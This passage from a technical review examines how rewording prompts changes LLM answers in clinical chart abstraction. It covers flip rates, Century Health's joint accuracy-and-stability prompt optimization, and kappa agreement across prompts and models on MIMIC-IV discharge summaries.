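| Mistral 7B, impossible examples | 0.871 | 0.311 | about 1,500 | about 30 |

The four models performed similarly with the flat template, but their performance and types of error differed with the nested one. MedGemma's recall fell from 0.885 to 0.559 while its precision rose slightly, so it mostly left out measurements. Mistral, when prompted without examples, put numbers in fields that should have been blank about 790 times, up from 250 with the flat template. Morgado and colleagues consider an invented measurement worse than a missing one, so by their standard Mistral's errors were more serious.

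Software had to convert the nested replies into a table, and some of the losses may have occurred in that step, although GPT-OSS's replies came through intact. The published results also appear to contain a copying error, because Llama 3, GPT-OSS and MedGemma have identical figures on all five measures with the flat template and ordinary worked examples. None of the rows above has this problem, but the exact numbers are less reliable than the overall pattern.

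### Changing the wording or changing the task

Of the four studies, only the Portuguese one used prompts that clearly requested the same facts each time. The twelve professionals worked from the same task descriptions, and their prompts were reviewed for quality, but the paper reports no check that the prompts meant the same thing. In one example, the model is asked whether the patient meets "the definition of drug abuse" but is given no definition, so another writer could reasonably have excluded past use. McMurry and colleagues deliberately added criteria, and Hier and colleagues varied both the length and the specificity of the definitions.

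Unlike a rewording, a new criterion should change some answers. Of GPT-5.2's 83 apparent false-positive entries on the multiple sclerosis notes, four inferred a symptom from a drug, such as spasticity because the patient took baclofen. Hier and colleagues suggest testing a rule that forbids such inferences. If the rule removed those four entries, the flip rate would rise, but the data would improve. A tester would need labels that follow the new rule to recognize the improvement.

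The researchers reviewed the 83 entries and judged 45 to be probably valid findings that the human labelers had missed. A prompt that made the model more thorough could therefore lower its score by producing correct findings that the labels omit.

Longer criteria did not reliably improve accuracy. The longest prompt was not the best for any of McMurry and colleagues' four models, even though it most resembled the guidelines behind the reference standard. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested added explanations separately from rewording, using questions about breast cancer. The explanations generally changed accuracy by only one or two points. This may be because a model can already interpret terms like "cough" or the side of a tumor without an explanation. A local definition, like the emergency-room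 exclusion at Stanford, is harder to infer.

Missing instructions are a bigger problem. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. On general multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts and by 2 to 3 across those with instructions. The models were small, and instructions did not help on every dataset. Still, an abstraction prompt normally states the field and its permitted answers, so studies of minimal prompts probably exaggerate the risk that prompt wording poses to a hospital.

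*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) also reports that, across 132,000 prompt variations, prompts with higher average scores varied less in score when their style changed, and that specialist terms and explicit directions were common in the stable prompts. The link between high scores and stability is partly arithmetic, because scores close to 100% have little room to vary.

*Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models* compared two prompts that differed in both wording and criteria. One gave only the task and output format. The other came from three rounds in which 19 senior clinicians reviewed item definitions and scoring criteria. The comparison can show whether expert criteria help, but not whether another hospital's rewording of the same criteria would give the same scores. To learn both, a team could first reword the prompt with the criteria fixed and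 then add the new criteria to the original wording.

### Patients hidden in the averages

All four studies report their prompt comparisons as overall scores, and none states how many patients' answers changed. In the ten-note test, a fairly large difference could come from very few answers. The reported recall is an average over 17 categories, so if only one note has tremor, changing that note's tremor answer moves the average by 1/17, or about 0.06. Two changed answers could produce the largest recall difference in the test, 0.089, but so could a dozen whose effects mostly canceled out.

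Saukkoriipi and colleagues put 1,664 questions about 183 patients to 14 models in two equivalent wordings, with random sampling switched off, and compared each model's answers to the two. One small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had similar accuracy with both wordings (50.4% with the first and 51.2% with the second), but its two answers had the same meaning only 43.4% of the time.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was far more consistent. Its accuracy was 95.3% with one wording and 94.2% with the other, and 97.3% of its answers agreed, so about 45 changed. An oncologist reviewed 38 pairs in which automatic grading had marked one answer right and the other wrong. In 16 of them, or 0.96% of all questions, one wording produced the correct fact and the other a clinically significant error. At that rate, about 96 entries in a registry of 10,000 would have a clinically significant error under one wording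 but not under an equivalent one.

The rate in practice may be higher. The oncologist who made the reference standard labeled the records twice, two months apart, and gave the same answer 87.4% of the time. The team then excluded the 242 questions whose answers had changed. This made the reference standard more consistent but removed the facts that were hardest to determine, for which prompt wording probably matters most.

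### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Comparing the 2024 study with the 2026 ones cannot show whether newer models are less sensitive to prompts, because the tasks, scoring and kinds of prompt change all differ. Comparisons within a study are more useful. In the tests on Portuguese reports, GPT-OSS, released in 2025, was unaffected by a change that greatly worsened the performance of Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. But MedGemma was also released in 2025, and its F1 fell further than Mistral's without worked examples. MedGemma was the smallest of the four models, so size may explain more of the difference than age does.

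In the Finnish results, agreement between the two wordings also tended to rise with model size. It was 83.2% for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 96.3% with 27 billion. For Llama 3.1, it was 94.2% with 8 billion and 97.3% with 70 billion. But Qwen3 reached 95.3% with only 4 billion, so small models can be fairly consistent too. Medical training made no clear difference across sizes. MedGemma had higher agreement than Gemma at the small size and lower agreement at the large one.

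In the older Llama 2 family, larger models were no less sensitive to prompt wording. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.156 in the 70-billion-parameter model, and the largest model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Saukkoriipi and colleagues found much less variation in large models, although they used different tests. The most likely explanation is that large models have become less sensitive to wording since 2023.

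Leading models are still sensitive to prompt changes. Romanou and colleagues found that changed inputs reduced accuracy about as much for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 as for open models. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), researchers trained a model to find equivalent rewordings that cause factual errors. On one set of questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, it failed on about 10% of individual rewordings, and on at least one rewording of about 25% of the questions. These rewordings were designed to cause errors, so ordinary edits should cause fewer.

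Medical exam questions are weak evidence about chart abstraction because they test general knowledge with a few answer options, whereas an abstractor must find one patient's facts in a long record. The format alone can also change most of a model's answers. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) changed 59.1% of MedGemma's answers by shuffling the options. Memorized questions may distort results as well. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) suggests memorization as a possible reason why rewording hurts performance more on older benchmarks.

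The newest model in the four clinical studies, GPT-5.2 from December 2025, was tested on only ten notes, too few to settle whether such models give stable answers about charts when prompts are reworded. The best recent evidence on individual answers comes from outside medicine. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge whether work tasks are exposed to automation. Another model reworded the instructions three times, keeping every field name, permitted value, threshold and rule. On 1,000 tasks, between 11% and 16% of the yes/no labels changed, mostly in borderline cases.

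That is several times the rate for the best models on the Finnish records, even though the Gemini model is newer. The difference is probably due to the questions, since a tumor's side is usually written down, while exposure to automation is a matter of judgment. Chart fields also vary in how much judgment they require. In the Finnish records, the models did well on facts that pathology reports state outright and worse on whether treatment came before surgery, where accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across models. Even with a recent model, a hospital therefore has more reason to test rewordings on fields that need interpretation than on fields where a clinician has already written the answer.

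## Century Health's test of reworded prompts

Century Health, whose abstraction software serves drug makers and disease registries, tested reworded prompts on multiple sclerosis subtype, a field that often needs interpretation. Kolbeinsson and colleagues, who all work at the company, published the results in January 2026. They counted how often answers changed, checked whether confidence or accuracy predicted the changes, and then tried to produce prompts that were both accurate and stable. They conclude that anyone validating a clinical language model should test prompt stability as well as accuracy. Their measurements support that conclusion better than their attempt to optimize prompts does.

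### CHARM and the subtype field

Century Health's system, the Century Health Abstraction and Retrieval Model (CHARM), turns free-text notes into structured fields. Its users include a multiple sclerosis registry built by a Rocky Mountain clinic and Nira Medical, a network of neurology practices. In an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *Using AI to Power a Real-World MS Disease Registry* (2025), the registry's leaders describe a continuously updated dataset of thousands of patients. They want researchers to use it to study, among other questions, how therapies perform across subtypes.

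If the registry extracts subtype again after someone edits the prompt, the edit could make some patients appear to have moved from relapsing-remitting to secondary progressive disease when nothing in their notes had changed. A comparison of treatments by subtype would then count those patients in the wrong group.

Pennic (2026), in *Century Health Raises $5M for CHARM AI Platform*, reports that CHARM was 97% accurate when checked against clinical experts, but doesn't say which fields or how many records were checked. Two prompts that are each 97% accurate can still disagree on up to 6% of entries. The prompt experiments don't test the 97% figure, because the researchers ran publicly available models rather than CHARM.

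### One abstraction task and two related ones

For the subtype task, the researchers used up to 100 de-identified neurology notes from patients with confirmed multiple sclerosis. The model had to choose one of the six permitted answers and record only what the note documented, so the right answer for the invented note with the cane would be Not Documented. The labels came from structured data combined with expert review. The team kept ambiguous notes and flagged them for separate analysis because a model could do harm by reading too much into them. The paper gives no separate results for these notes.

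The other two tasks come from MedAlign, a Stanford dataset. Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023) asked 15 clinicians to write instructions for an imagined AI assistant, such as a request to summarize a patient's last annual physical. The researchers matched the instructions to real patient records, and clinicians wrote reference answers for 303 of the instruction-record pairs. Nine clinicians then judged answers from six models. They marked an answer incorrect if it was clinically inappropriate, contained an error that would change the clinical interpretation, or failed to address the instruction.

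Century Health made two yes/no tasks out of this material:

- **Applicability:** does the chart support the instruction? A question about smoking history, for instance, doesn't apply to an infant.
- **Correctness:** did a clinician judge another model's answer to be correct? The model sees the instruction, the chart evidence, the answer and, where there is one, the clinician's reference answer.

Only the subtype task is chart abstraction in the usual sense. The applicability task resembles an abstractor's decision about whether a chart contains enough information to fill a field. The correctness task is closer to the job of the judge model that Stanford used to check ChatEHR's summaries. Prompt stability also matters for a judge, but a high flip rate on the correctness task is a poor guide to how many registry entries would change.

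Clinicians may also disagree about the MedAlign labels. When several clinicians ranked the same models' answers, the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Counting the flips

For each case, the researchers compared the answer under a base prompt with the answers under K reworded prompts, where K was 3. A language model wrote the rewordings. The flip rate for case *i* is

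> flip rate*ᵢ* = (number of rewordings whose answer differs from the base answer) ÷ K

With three rewordings, the flip rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the base prompt and two rewordings give Not Documented for the invented note and the other rewording gives secondary progressive, the flip rate is 1/3. If the base prompt gives secondary progressive and all three rewordings give Not Documented, the flip rate is 1, even though the rewordings agree and are correct. The formula compares each rewording with the base prompt, whether or not the base prompt's answer is correct.

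The paper also defines a stricter yes/no measure, which counts a case as flipped if any rewording changes its answer. The figures published for the optimization experiment use the first definition. Each is the share of 450 answers that changed (50 cases, three rewordings and three runs), so a rate of 30.9% means 139 changed answers. Those changes could have affected between 31% and 93% of cases, depending on how they were distributed.

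In a check on 50 cases, the flip rate correlated strongly with the score from *ProSA*, which compares every pair of prompts instead of comparing each with a base prompt. This supports the formula. The rewordings are less well supported, because the paper describes no check that they kept the original meaning, such as the two-way implication test that Alkaeed and colleagues used. Kolbeinsson and colleagues acknowledge that model-written rewordings may not cover the variation found in practice, including vendor templates, local formatting and non-native speakers' phrasing. The paper also reports no repeat runs of the unchanged prompt, so an unknown share of the flips may be random variation.

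### Confidence is a weak guide to stability

If a model were reliably less confident about the answers that flip, a hospital could find them without running reworded prompts. The researchers tested this with MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, on the applicability task. They measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. A model that gives Yes 95% and No 5% has a margin of 0.90.

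Answers that never flipped mostly had margins close to 1. At higher flip rates, margins were typically lower and varied more. But the Spearman correlation between margin and stability, which compares how the cases rank on each measure on a scale from −1 to 1, was only 0.204. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur in 5.6% of samples (p = 0.056). These two figures imply a sample of about 88 cases, so small that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.4. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call the result borderline and conclude that certainty is not a reliable proxy for stability.

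*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found a closer link in a larger test on medical images. It measured confidence by entropy, which is high when a model's probabilities are spread across several answers. For a yes/no question, entropy and margin rank cases in the same order. In a model given extra training to reduce flips, entropy predicted which of 861 answers would flip with an AUROC of 0.823, where 0.5 is chance. The link may be stronger in some models than in MedGemma 4B, or 88 cases may have been too few to measure it well. A hospital would have to check its own model before using confidence in place of reworded prompts.

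The experiment compared the margin only with the flip rate, and neither measures whether an answer is right. The paper suggests that stable answers may be more trustworthy, but showing this would require comparing stability with correctness.

The researchers had planned to use conformal prediction to construct a set of plausible answers for each case, calibrated to contain the right answer about 90% of the time. They would then compare the sets for stable and unstable cases by average size and by how often they contained the right answer, and correlate set size with flip rate. The paper doesn't report any of these results. Its results section uses the margin instead, although its limitations section still describes the experiment as one about set sizes. An appendix does give conformal results for models as a whole, with sets that contained the right answer about 90% to 97% of the time.

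This gap affects one of the paper's main claims, that a model can look well calibrated and still change its answers when someone rewords the prompt. The paper's evidence for this is indirect, because the margin measures confidence rather than calibration, and the paper reports no expected calibration error to compare with the flip rates. The claim is still plausible, since calibration is only a group average.

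### Equally accurate prompts can differ in stability

The second experiment used Llama 3 70B on the applicability task. The researchers generated several prompts with the same meaning, measured each one's accuracy, and then reworded each one three times to calculate its flip rate. Prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates, and some of the accurate ones were unstable.

Some of that variation is probably due to chance. Each flip rate depends on only three rewordings, and another three could give a different figure. A second set of rewordings for each prompt would have shown whether the unstable prompts stayed unstable. The general point doesn't depend on this plot, though, because the earlier example of two prompts that were each 90% accurate illustrates it.

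Across models, accuracy and stability tended to go together. Larger models were usually better on both, which fits the results from the Finnish records. A hospital that chooses a more capable model will therefore probably get fewer flips too, but its prompt for that model may still be unstable.

### Optimizing for accuracy and stability together

Century Health's usual method is to have annotators correct the model's output and to revise the prompt until it makes fewer errors on labeled cases. For the third experiment, the researchers automated the revision and gave each prompt P a score that also rewards stability:

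> J(P) = performance weight × F(P) + stability weight × S(P)

F(P) is the prompt's accuracy and S(P) is its flip rate with a minus sign, so fewer flips mean a higher score. The optimizer then repeats four steps:

1. **Evaluate.** Run the current prompt on the labeled cases to get its accuracy. Have a language model reword the prompt, run the rewordings on the same cases, and calculate the flip rate.
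2. **Collect failures.** Pick out the cases with wrong answers and the cases whose answers flip most.
3. **Propose.** Give a language model the current prompt, its scores and the failures, and ask for several new prompts.
4. **Select.** Score every new prompt with J. If the best one beats the current prompt, it becomes the current prompt. Otherwise nothing changes.

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row bring no improvement. With 50 cases and three rewordings, scoring one prompt for both accuracy and flips takes 200 model calls, compared with 50 for accuracy alone.

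The researchers ran an accuracy-only version of the optimizer, with the stability weight set to zero, and a joint version, with both weights set to 0.5. In the joint version, J is half the difference between accuracy and flip rate. They tried both versions on three tasks with three models and repeated each run with three random seeds, using the same 50 cases per task.

The table gives the results at the end of the runs, in percent, with accuracy-only optimization before each arrow and joint optimization after it. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the three seeds. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the change in accuracy minus the change in flip rate. Since J is accuracy minus flip rate, divided by two, a positive number means that joint optimization achieved a higher J, the measure it optimizes.

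| Task and model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Net change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicability** | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7 → 78.7 | 7.8 ± 1.7 → 4.7 ± 2.5 | −0.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3 → 52.7 | 30.9 ± 9.8 → 3.6 ± 1.4 | +16.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3 → 64.7 | 24.9 ± 6.7 → 24.2 ± 2.5 | +0.1 |
| **Correctness** | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0 → 65.3 | 8.9 ± 4.4 → 1.8 ± 0.6 | +4.4 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7 → 57.3 | 22.9 ± 9.0 → 16.9 ± 3.1 | +2.6 |
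| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0 → 53.3 | 45.3 ± 4.3 → 26.2 ± 4.1 | +14.4 |
| **MS subtype** | | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 → 84.0 | 7.3 ± 4.8 → 8.2 ± 3.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7 → 68.0 | 22.0 ± 0.0 → 19.6 ± 4.7 | −6.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3 → 88.0 | 17.1 ± 1.7 → 15.6 ± 0.3 | +2.2 |

The flip rate was lower with joint optimization in eight of the nine pairs of task and model. If the stability term had no effect, eight or more of nine would improve only about 2% of the time, so it probably did make prompts more stable on these cases. (The pairs share cases and models, which makes that 2% approximate.)

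In four of the eight, however, the improvement was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. The variation across seeds also reflects only part of the uncertainty, because the seeds change the optimizer's random choices but not the 50 cases. Each case accounts for 2 percentage points of accuracy, and an accuracy of 63% measured on 50 cases has a margin of error of about 13 points.

The clear improvements were all in the two MedAlign tasks. On MS subtype, the only true abstraction task, Haiku's flip rate rose slightly, and the other two models improved by 2.4 and 1.5 points, which is within the spread between seeds. Llama-4 Maverick also lost almost 9 points of accuracy on this task. Its joint score was lower after joint optimization than after accuracy-only optimization, even though only joint optimization was designed to raise that score. The experiment therefore provides little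 evidence that joint optimization would help a registry that abstracts subtype.

The flip rates may be more useful to a registry than the attempt to reduce them. Even Haiku, the steadiest model on MS subtype, changed 7% to 8% of its answers when the prompt was reworded. GPT-OSS-20B was about 4 percentage points more accurate, which is only two cases in 50, but changed its answers roughly twice as often. A registry might prefer GPT-OSS-20B if the prompt will never change, but Haiku could be the better choice if several teams edit it.

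### Stable answers can be wrong

A model that answers Yes to every question has a flip rate of zero, but if half the correct answers are Yes, it is only 50% accurate and useless. This is the most serious objection to treating stability as a goal, and the largest improvement in the table illustrates it.

Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate on applicability fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy also fell, from 63.3% to 52.7%. The published average and spread imply that the model was right on 26, 26 and 27 of the 50 cases with the three jointly optimized prompts, which is close to chance on a yes/no task. One possible explanation is that the optimizer found prompts that push the model toward the same answer almost every time. This is unconfirmed because the paper doesn't report how many of the 50 cases had Yes as the correct answer or how often the model said Yes.

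The scoring formula would reward a useless prompt that always produces Yes. If the right answers are evenly split between Yes and No, that prompt gets a J of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.50 − 0.5 × 0). This is higher than Llama-4 Maverick's average results, which correspond to about 0.16 with accuracy-only optimization and 0.246 with joint optimization.

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt optimizer at Massachusetts General Hospital that produced nearly useless prompts of this kind. The optimizer searched for instructions to detect brain fog after COVID, which was recorded in 3% of the notes. In two of seven rounds, the prompt found none of the affected patients in the validation notes, yet accuracy was between 95% and 97%. Cagan and colleagues didn't measure flips, but a model that answers No for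 almost every note would have few. Accuracy and flip rate can therefore both look excellent for a rare finding even when the model misses every patient who has it.

The flip rate also sets a minimum for how many errors persist across rewordings. In the joint runs, Llama-4 Maverick gave 71 wrong answers out of 150 under the base prompts. Only 16 answers changed across all the rewordings, so the model was wrong under all four wordings in at least 55 cases, more than a third of the 150. A hospital that sent an answer to a person only when reworded prompts disagreed would miss all of those errors.

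Fewer flips may not mean higher accuracy after another team rewords the prompt. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to flip, the accuracy-only prompts would be about 55% accurate after a rewording (0.633 × 0.691 + 0.367 × 0.309), and the jointly optimized ones would be about 52%. The accuracy-only prompts would lose more accuracy but still be slightly ahead. Real flips may not be spread so evenly, so Faghih and colleagues separately measure how often right answers become wrong and how often wrong answers become right. A single flip rate combines the two, although only the first lowers accuracy.

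A registry may still accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for reproducible data. Haiku's result on correctness could be an example, since the model gave 4 fewer right answers out of 150 while its changed answers fell from 40 to 8 out of 450. How much accuracy to give up depends on the field, and weighting accuracy and stability equally hides that decision. Anyone who thinks a point of accuracy is worth more than about 2.6 points of flip rate would have kept Llama-4 Maverick's accuracy-only prompts for applicability.

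A safer rule would set a minimum accuracy for each permitted answer and then choose the most stable prompt that meets it. A prompt that always produces Yes would fail because it gets every No case wrong. Another option is to optimize accuracy across the rewordings, so that a stable wrong answer doesn't improve a prompt's score. Wan et al. (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, take roughly this approach and report that their prompts keep their accuracy under paraphrasing better than prompts from an accuracy-only search.

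### Prompts chosen and scored on the same cases

The paper describes its cases as held out, which normally means they weren't used in development. In the third experiment, though, the optimizer used the 50 cases to find failures, gave those failures to the model that wrote the new prompts, and chose among the prompts by their scores on the same cases. The table also reports scores on those 50 cases, so it doesn't show how the chosen prompts would perform on new notes.

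If researchers compare several prompts on a set of labeled cases and report the best prompt's score on those same cases, that score tends to be too high, even if no model was trained. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the prompt with the best score is often one that happened to suit the sample.

Other studies give an idea of the size of the effect:

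- In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the cases used for tuning and 5.2 points on new ones.
- In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts were both right on 16 of 24 development cases, but their accuracy differed by more than 8 points on 120 new cases.
- In one version of the brain-fog experiment, Cagan and colleagues got an F1 of 0.47 on the 200 notes used for development and zero on 200 others. At 3% prevalence, each set had only about six positive notes. For shortness of breath, which was in 23% of notes, F1 was slightly higher on the new notes.

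Both versions of Century Health's optimizer had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer than either result alone, but it may still be distorted. The accuracy-only version chose prompts that were accurate on these 50 cases, which probably inflates its accuracy and makes joint optimization seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. The joint version also chose prompts with few flips on these cases, so its flip rates would probably be higher on new notes. The true effects of joint optimization on accuracy and stability may well be smaller than the published ones.

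Kolbeinsson and colleagues write that MedAlign is for testing only and that they therefore did not use it for parameter tuning or "prompt pre-training". This is hard to reconcile with their third experiment, which optimized prompts on MedAlign cases for two of its three tasks. A copy of the dataset's official notes, in GitPedia's *Medalign*, allows evaluation only and forbids training or fine-tuning models on the data. Rewriting a prompt changes no model parameters, so it may not technically break that rule, but the cases no longer provide an independent test of the finished prompt. The Stanford researchers who released the data stress, in Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), that fair comparisons between models require test cases the models have never seen.

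The researchers could have improved the design by optimizing on one set of 50 cases and reporting accuracy and flips on another, with newly written rewordings. Each task probably had at least 50 labeled cases left over, since the study's limits were 100 cases for applicability, 200 for correctness and 100 for MS subtype.

### What the company does before a release

Century Health says it now tracks stability alongside accuracy when it validates prompts for CHARM. Whenever it updates a prompt or evaluates a new model, it measures flip rates across reworded versions and gives prompts with high instability an extra review before deployment. The paper gives no cutoff for high instability and doesn't report how many prompts the check has flagged or what reviewers found.

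This practice is easier to defend than the optimizer. When a flip count is used as a warning, a reviewer looks at the changed answers and can see whether the prompt is at fault or the notes are ambiguous. The count can't reward a useless prompt as J can, provided the company also checks accuracy for each permitted answer. The paper's broader proposal to include a stability test in validation needs only this kind of measurement. The researchers also suggest that a system could abstain on cases that are both uncertain and sensitive to the prompt, but they didn't test that.

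Kolbeinsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that fewer flips improve outcomes or reduce harm, and they call the link between prompt stability and patient safety indirect. Evidence about patients would be slow and expensive to collect. A registry could start with its own research results, by extracting subtype with two equivalent prompts and repeating a treatment comparison on both versions of the data. If the two versions favored different therapies, the registry would have reason to worry about its flip rate.

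## Prompt, model and answer categories in discharge summaries

Century Health had expert labels for its subtype cases, but most hospitals lack them for most fields. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, published in June 2026 by Martin Murin of the Basel company DryLabz, uses no labels. Murin ran the same discharge summaries through three prompts and two models and measured how often the answers agreed. Most disagreements between prompts were over the schema's distinction between a finding that the note rules out and one that it doesn't mention. For the main reason for admission, changing the model altered far more answers than changing the prompt, but that result depends heavily on which prompts and models Murin compared.

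### Three prompts and two models

The summaries come from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It has one discharge summary for each of 331,793 admissions. The schema includes 17 flags for findings such as living alone or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). The right answer for each flag is Yes if the note affirms the finding, No if the note explicitly rules it out, and Not Documented if the note doesn't mention it. The model also had to list the reasons for admission from a vocabulary of 47 terms, choose the main one, and fill in several single-choice fields such as mental status.

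Prompt A describes the task in prose. Prompt B tells the model to find the relevant text before it chooses each answer, and prompt C is a questionnaire with 25 numbered questions. Murin ran all three on GPT-5.4 and on GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model from the same supplier. *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano* (Willison, 2026) lists nano at about a twelfth of the larger model's price. Both models ran at temperature 0 with no reasoning mode and processed the same 1,500 summaries with every prompt. Nano processed another 5,000.

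The three prompts were not written independently. On an early set of 150 summaries, prompt C often gave different answers from prompts A and B, for instance No for cognitive impairment where they gave Not Documented. An automated procedure had GPT-5.4 rewrite prompt C to remove such differences, and two rounds cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. The published agreement figures describe the prompts after Murin had made this adjustment, so prompts from two separate teams would probably agree less.

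The prompts also differ slightly in meaning, so some of the measured disagreement comes from different rules rather than from prompt sensitivity. The published results don't show how much. Prompt A counts being uninsured as financial hardship, while prompt B forbids inferring hardship from insurance status. For a patient with delirium (temporary confusion) but no dementia, prompts A and C require No for cognitive impairment, while prompt B allows either No or Not Documented. Prompt A also lets the model record what a note "strongly implies", while prompt B limits it to the actual text.

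### Agreement beyond chance

Murin measured agreement on the flags with Cohen's kappa. In a simplified example with only Yes and No answers, two prompts each produce 10 Yes answers on the same 100 notes, and 6 notes get a Yes from both.

| | Prompt B: Yes | Prompt B: No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A: Yes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Prompt A: No | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The prompts agree on 92 notes (6 + 86), so the raw agreement is 92%. That looks excellent, but most of it comes from No being so common. If each prompt had scattered its 10 Yes answers at random, both would produce Yes on about 1% of notes (0.1 × 0.1) and No on about 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

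> kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 ÷ 0.18 = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The value depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes another definition, in which each rater answers by tossing a fair coin. Chance agreement would then be 50%, and the same table would give a kappa of 0.84. Cohen's version calculates chance agreement from each prompt's own share of Yes answers, which makes it much stricter when a finding is uncommon.

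Kappa can be too strict when nearly every answer is the same. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters had 97% agreement on one item but a multi-rater kappa of only 0.027. Murin therefore left out flags with fewer than ten Yes answers. In the comparison of the two models, this removed only the flag for a stated lack of social support.

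Researchers often describe kappa values in words. The scale in *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", although the paper calls these categories arbitrary. If the two prompts in the example shared 7 Yes answers instead of 6, kappa would rise to 0.67, which counts as substantial agreement. But a registry that used one prompt to find patients would still miss 3 of the 10 that the other prompt found.

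### When a note says nothing

On the flags, the two models had almost the same agreement between prompts until Murin merged No with Not Documented.

| Median kappa between prompts | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, No and Not Documented | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Yes against everything else | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Murin also sorted the smaller model's disagreements by type, using all 6,500 of its summaries. Of 24,523 disagreements, 68.6% were between No and Not Documented, 29.4% between Yes and Not Documented, and 1.9% between Yes and No. The paper doesn't specify whether each pair of prompts counts separately. If so, the prompts disagreed in about 7% of comparisons before the merge and about 2% after.

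Suppose a discharge summary says, "Alert and oriented, discharged home with her daughter." Under this schema, the right answer for the long-term cognitive impairment flag, which includes dementia, is Not Documented, because the sentence describes the patient on one day and nobody has recorded whether she has dementia. This answer is easy to confuse with No because she sounds mentally clear. The rewritten prompt C includes warnings against this inference and against answering No to home nursing or therapy just because the patient went home.

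The difference between No and "not documented" matters when somebody will act on the No, but not when a hospital only wants to count patients with documented dementia, because neither answer adds anyone to the count. A doctor about to prescribe penicillin can take some reassurance from "no known drug allergies", because it suggests that someone asked. If the record has no entry, someone still has to ask. Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*, the technical guide to one record system, gives a code for "no known allergies" but represents "not asked" by an empty result. Software that turned the empty result into No would hide the need to ask.

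The answer can also depend on which documents the model receives. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* examined 79 patients with no documented allergy. The drug charts of 78 recorded no known allergy, but the clinical notes of only 19 did. A model that read only the notes could correctly return Not Documented for the other 60, even though the hospital had recorded an answer for nearly all of them. This was a small audit on one ward, but any hospital that records allergies outside its notes could have the same problem.

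*Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* distinguishes a "strong no", where good information supports the absence of a disease, from a "weak no", where the information is poor, perhaps because nobody looked for the disease. A study that treats both as No may put patients with undiagnosed dementia into its comparison group.

Some registries decide field by field whether missing information counts as No. The American College of Cardiology's *CathPCI Registry Coder's Data Dictionary v5.1*, which covers procedures on the heart's arteries, tells abstractors to enter No for a family history of early coronary disease if the history is unknown or the patient is adopted. For tobacco use, it keeps "Unknown if ever smoked" separate from "Never". If one prompt returns No and another returns Not Documented, the registry entry would be the same for family history but different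 for smoking.

### What merging the answers shows

Merging two answers can never add disagreements, so a lower count is weak evidence on its own that the schema is at fault. Kappa is a somewhat better test because merging also raises the agreement expected by chance, so kappa can fall. On the smaller model, it fell for some pairs of prompts on three flags, including the one for do-not-resuscitate orders. Murin hypothesizes that the schema requires a distinction the model doesn't make consistently. Treating this as a hypothesis seems right, since differences between the prompts' rules could produce some of the same pattern.

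Murin also merged the answers after the models produced them. A prompt that asked for only Yes or No might get different answers, so a hospital that simplified its schema would need to repeat the test.

The medians are similar, at 0.69 and 0.68, but there are large differences between flags. The table gives the larger model's kappa minus the smaller model's, so a negative number means that agreement between prompts was lower for the larger model.

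| Flag | Three answers | No and Not Documented merged |
|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | −0.40 | +0.06 |
| Palliative care consultation | −0.38 | +0.09 |
| Referral to cardiac rehabilitation | −0.30 | +0.17 |
| Discussion of goals of care | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Cognitive impairment | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Median across flags | −0.02 | +0.10 |

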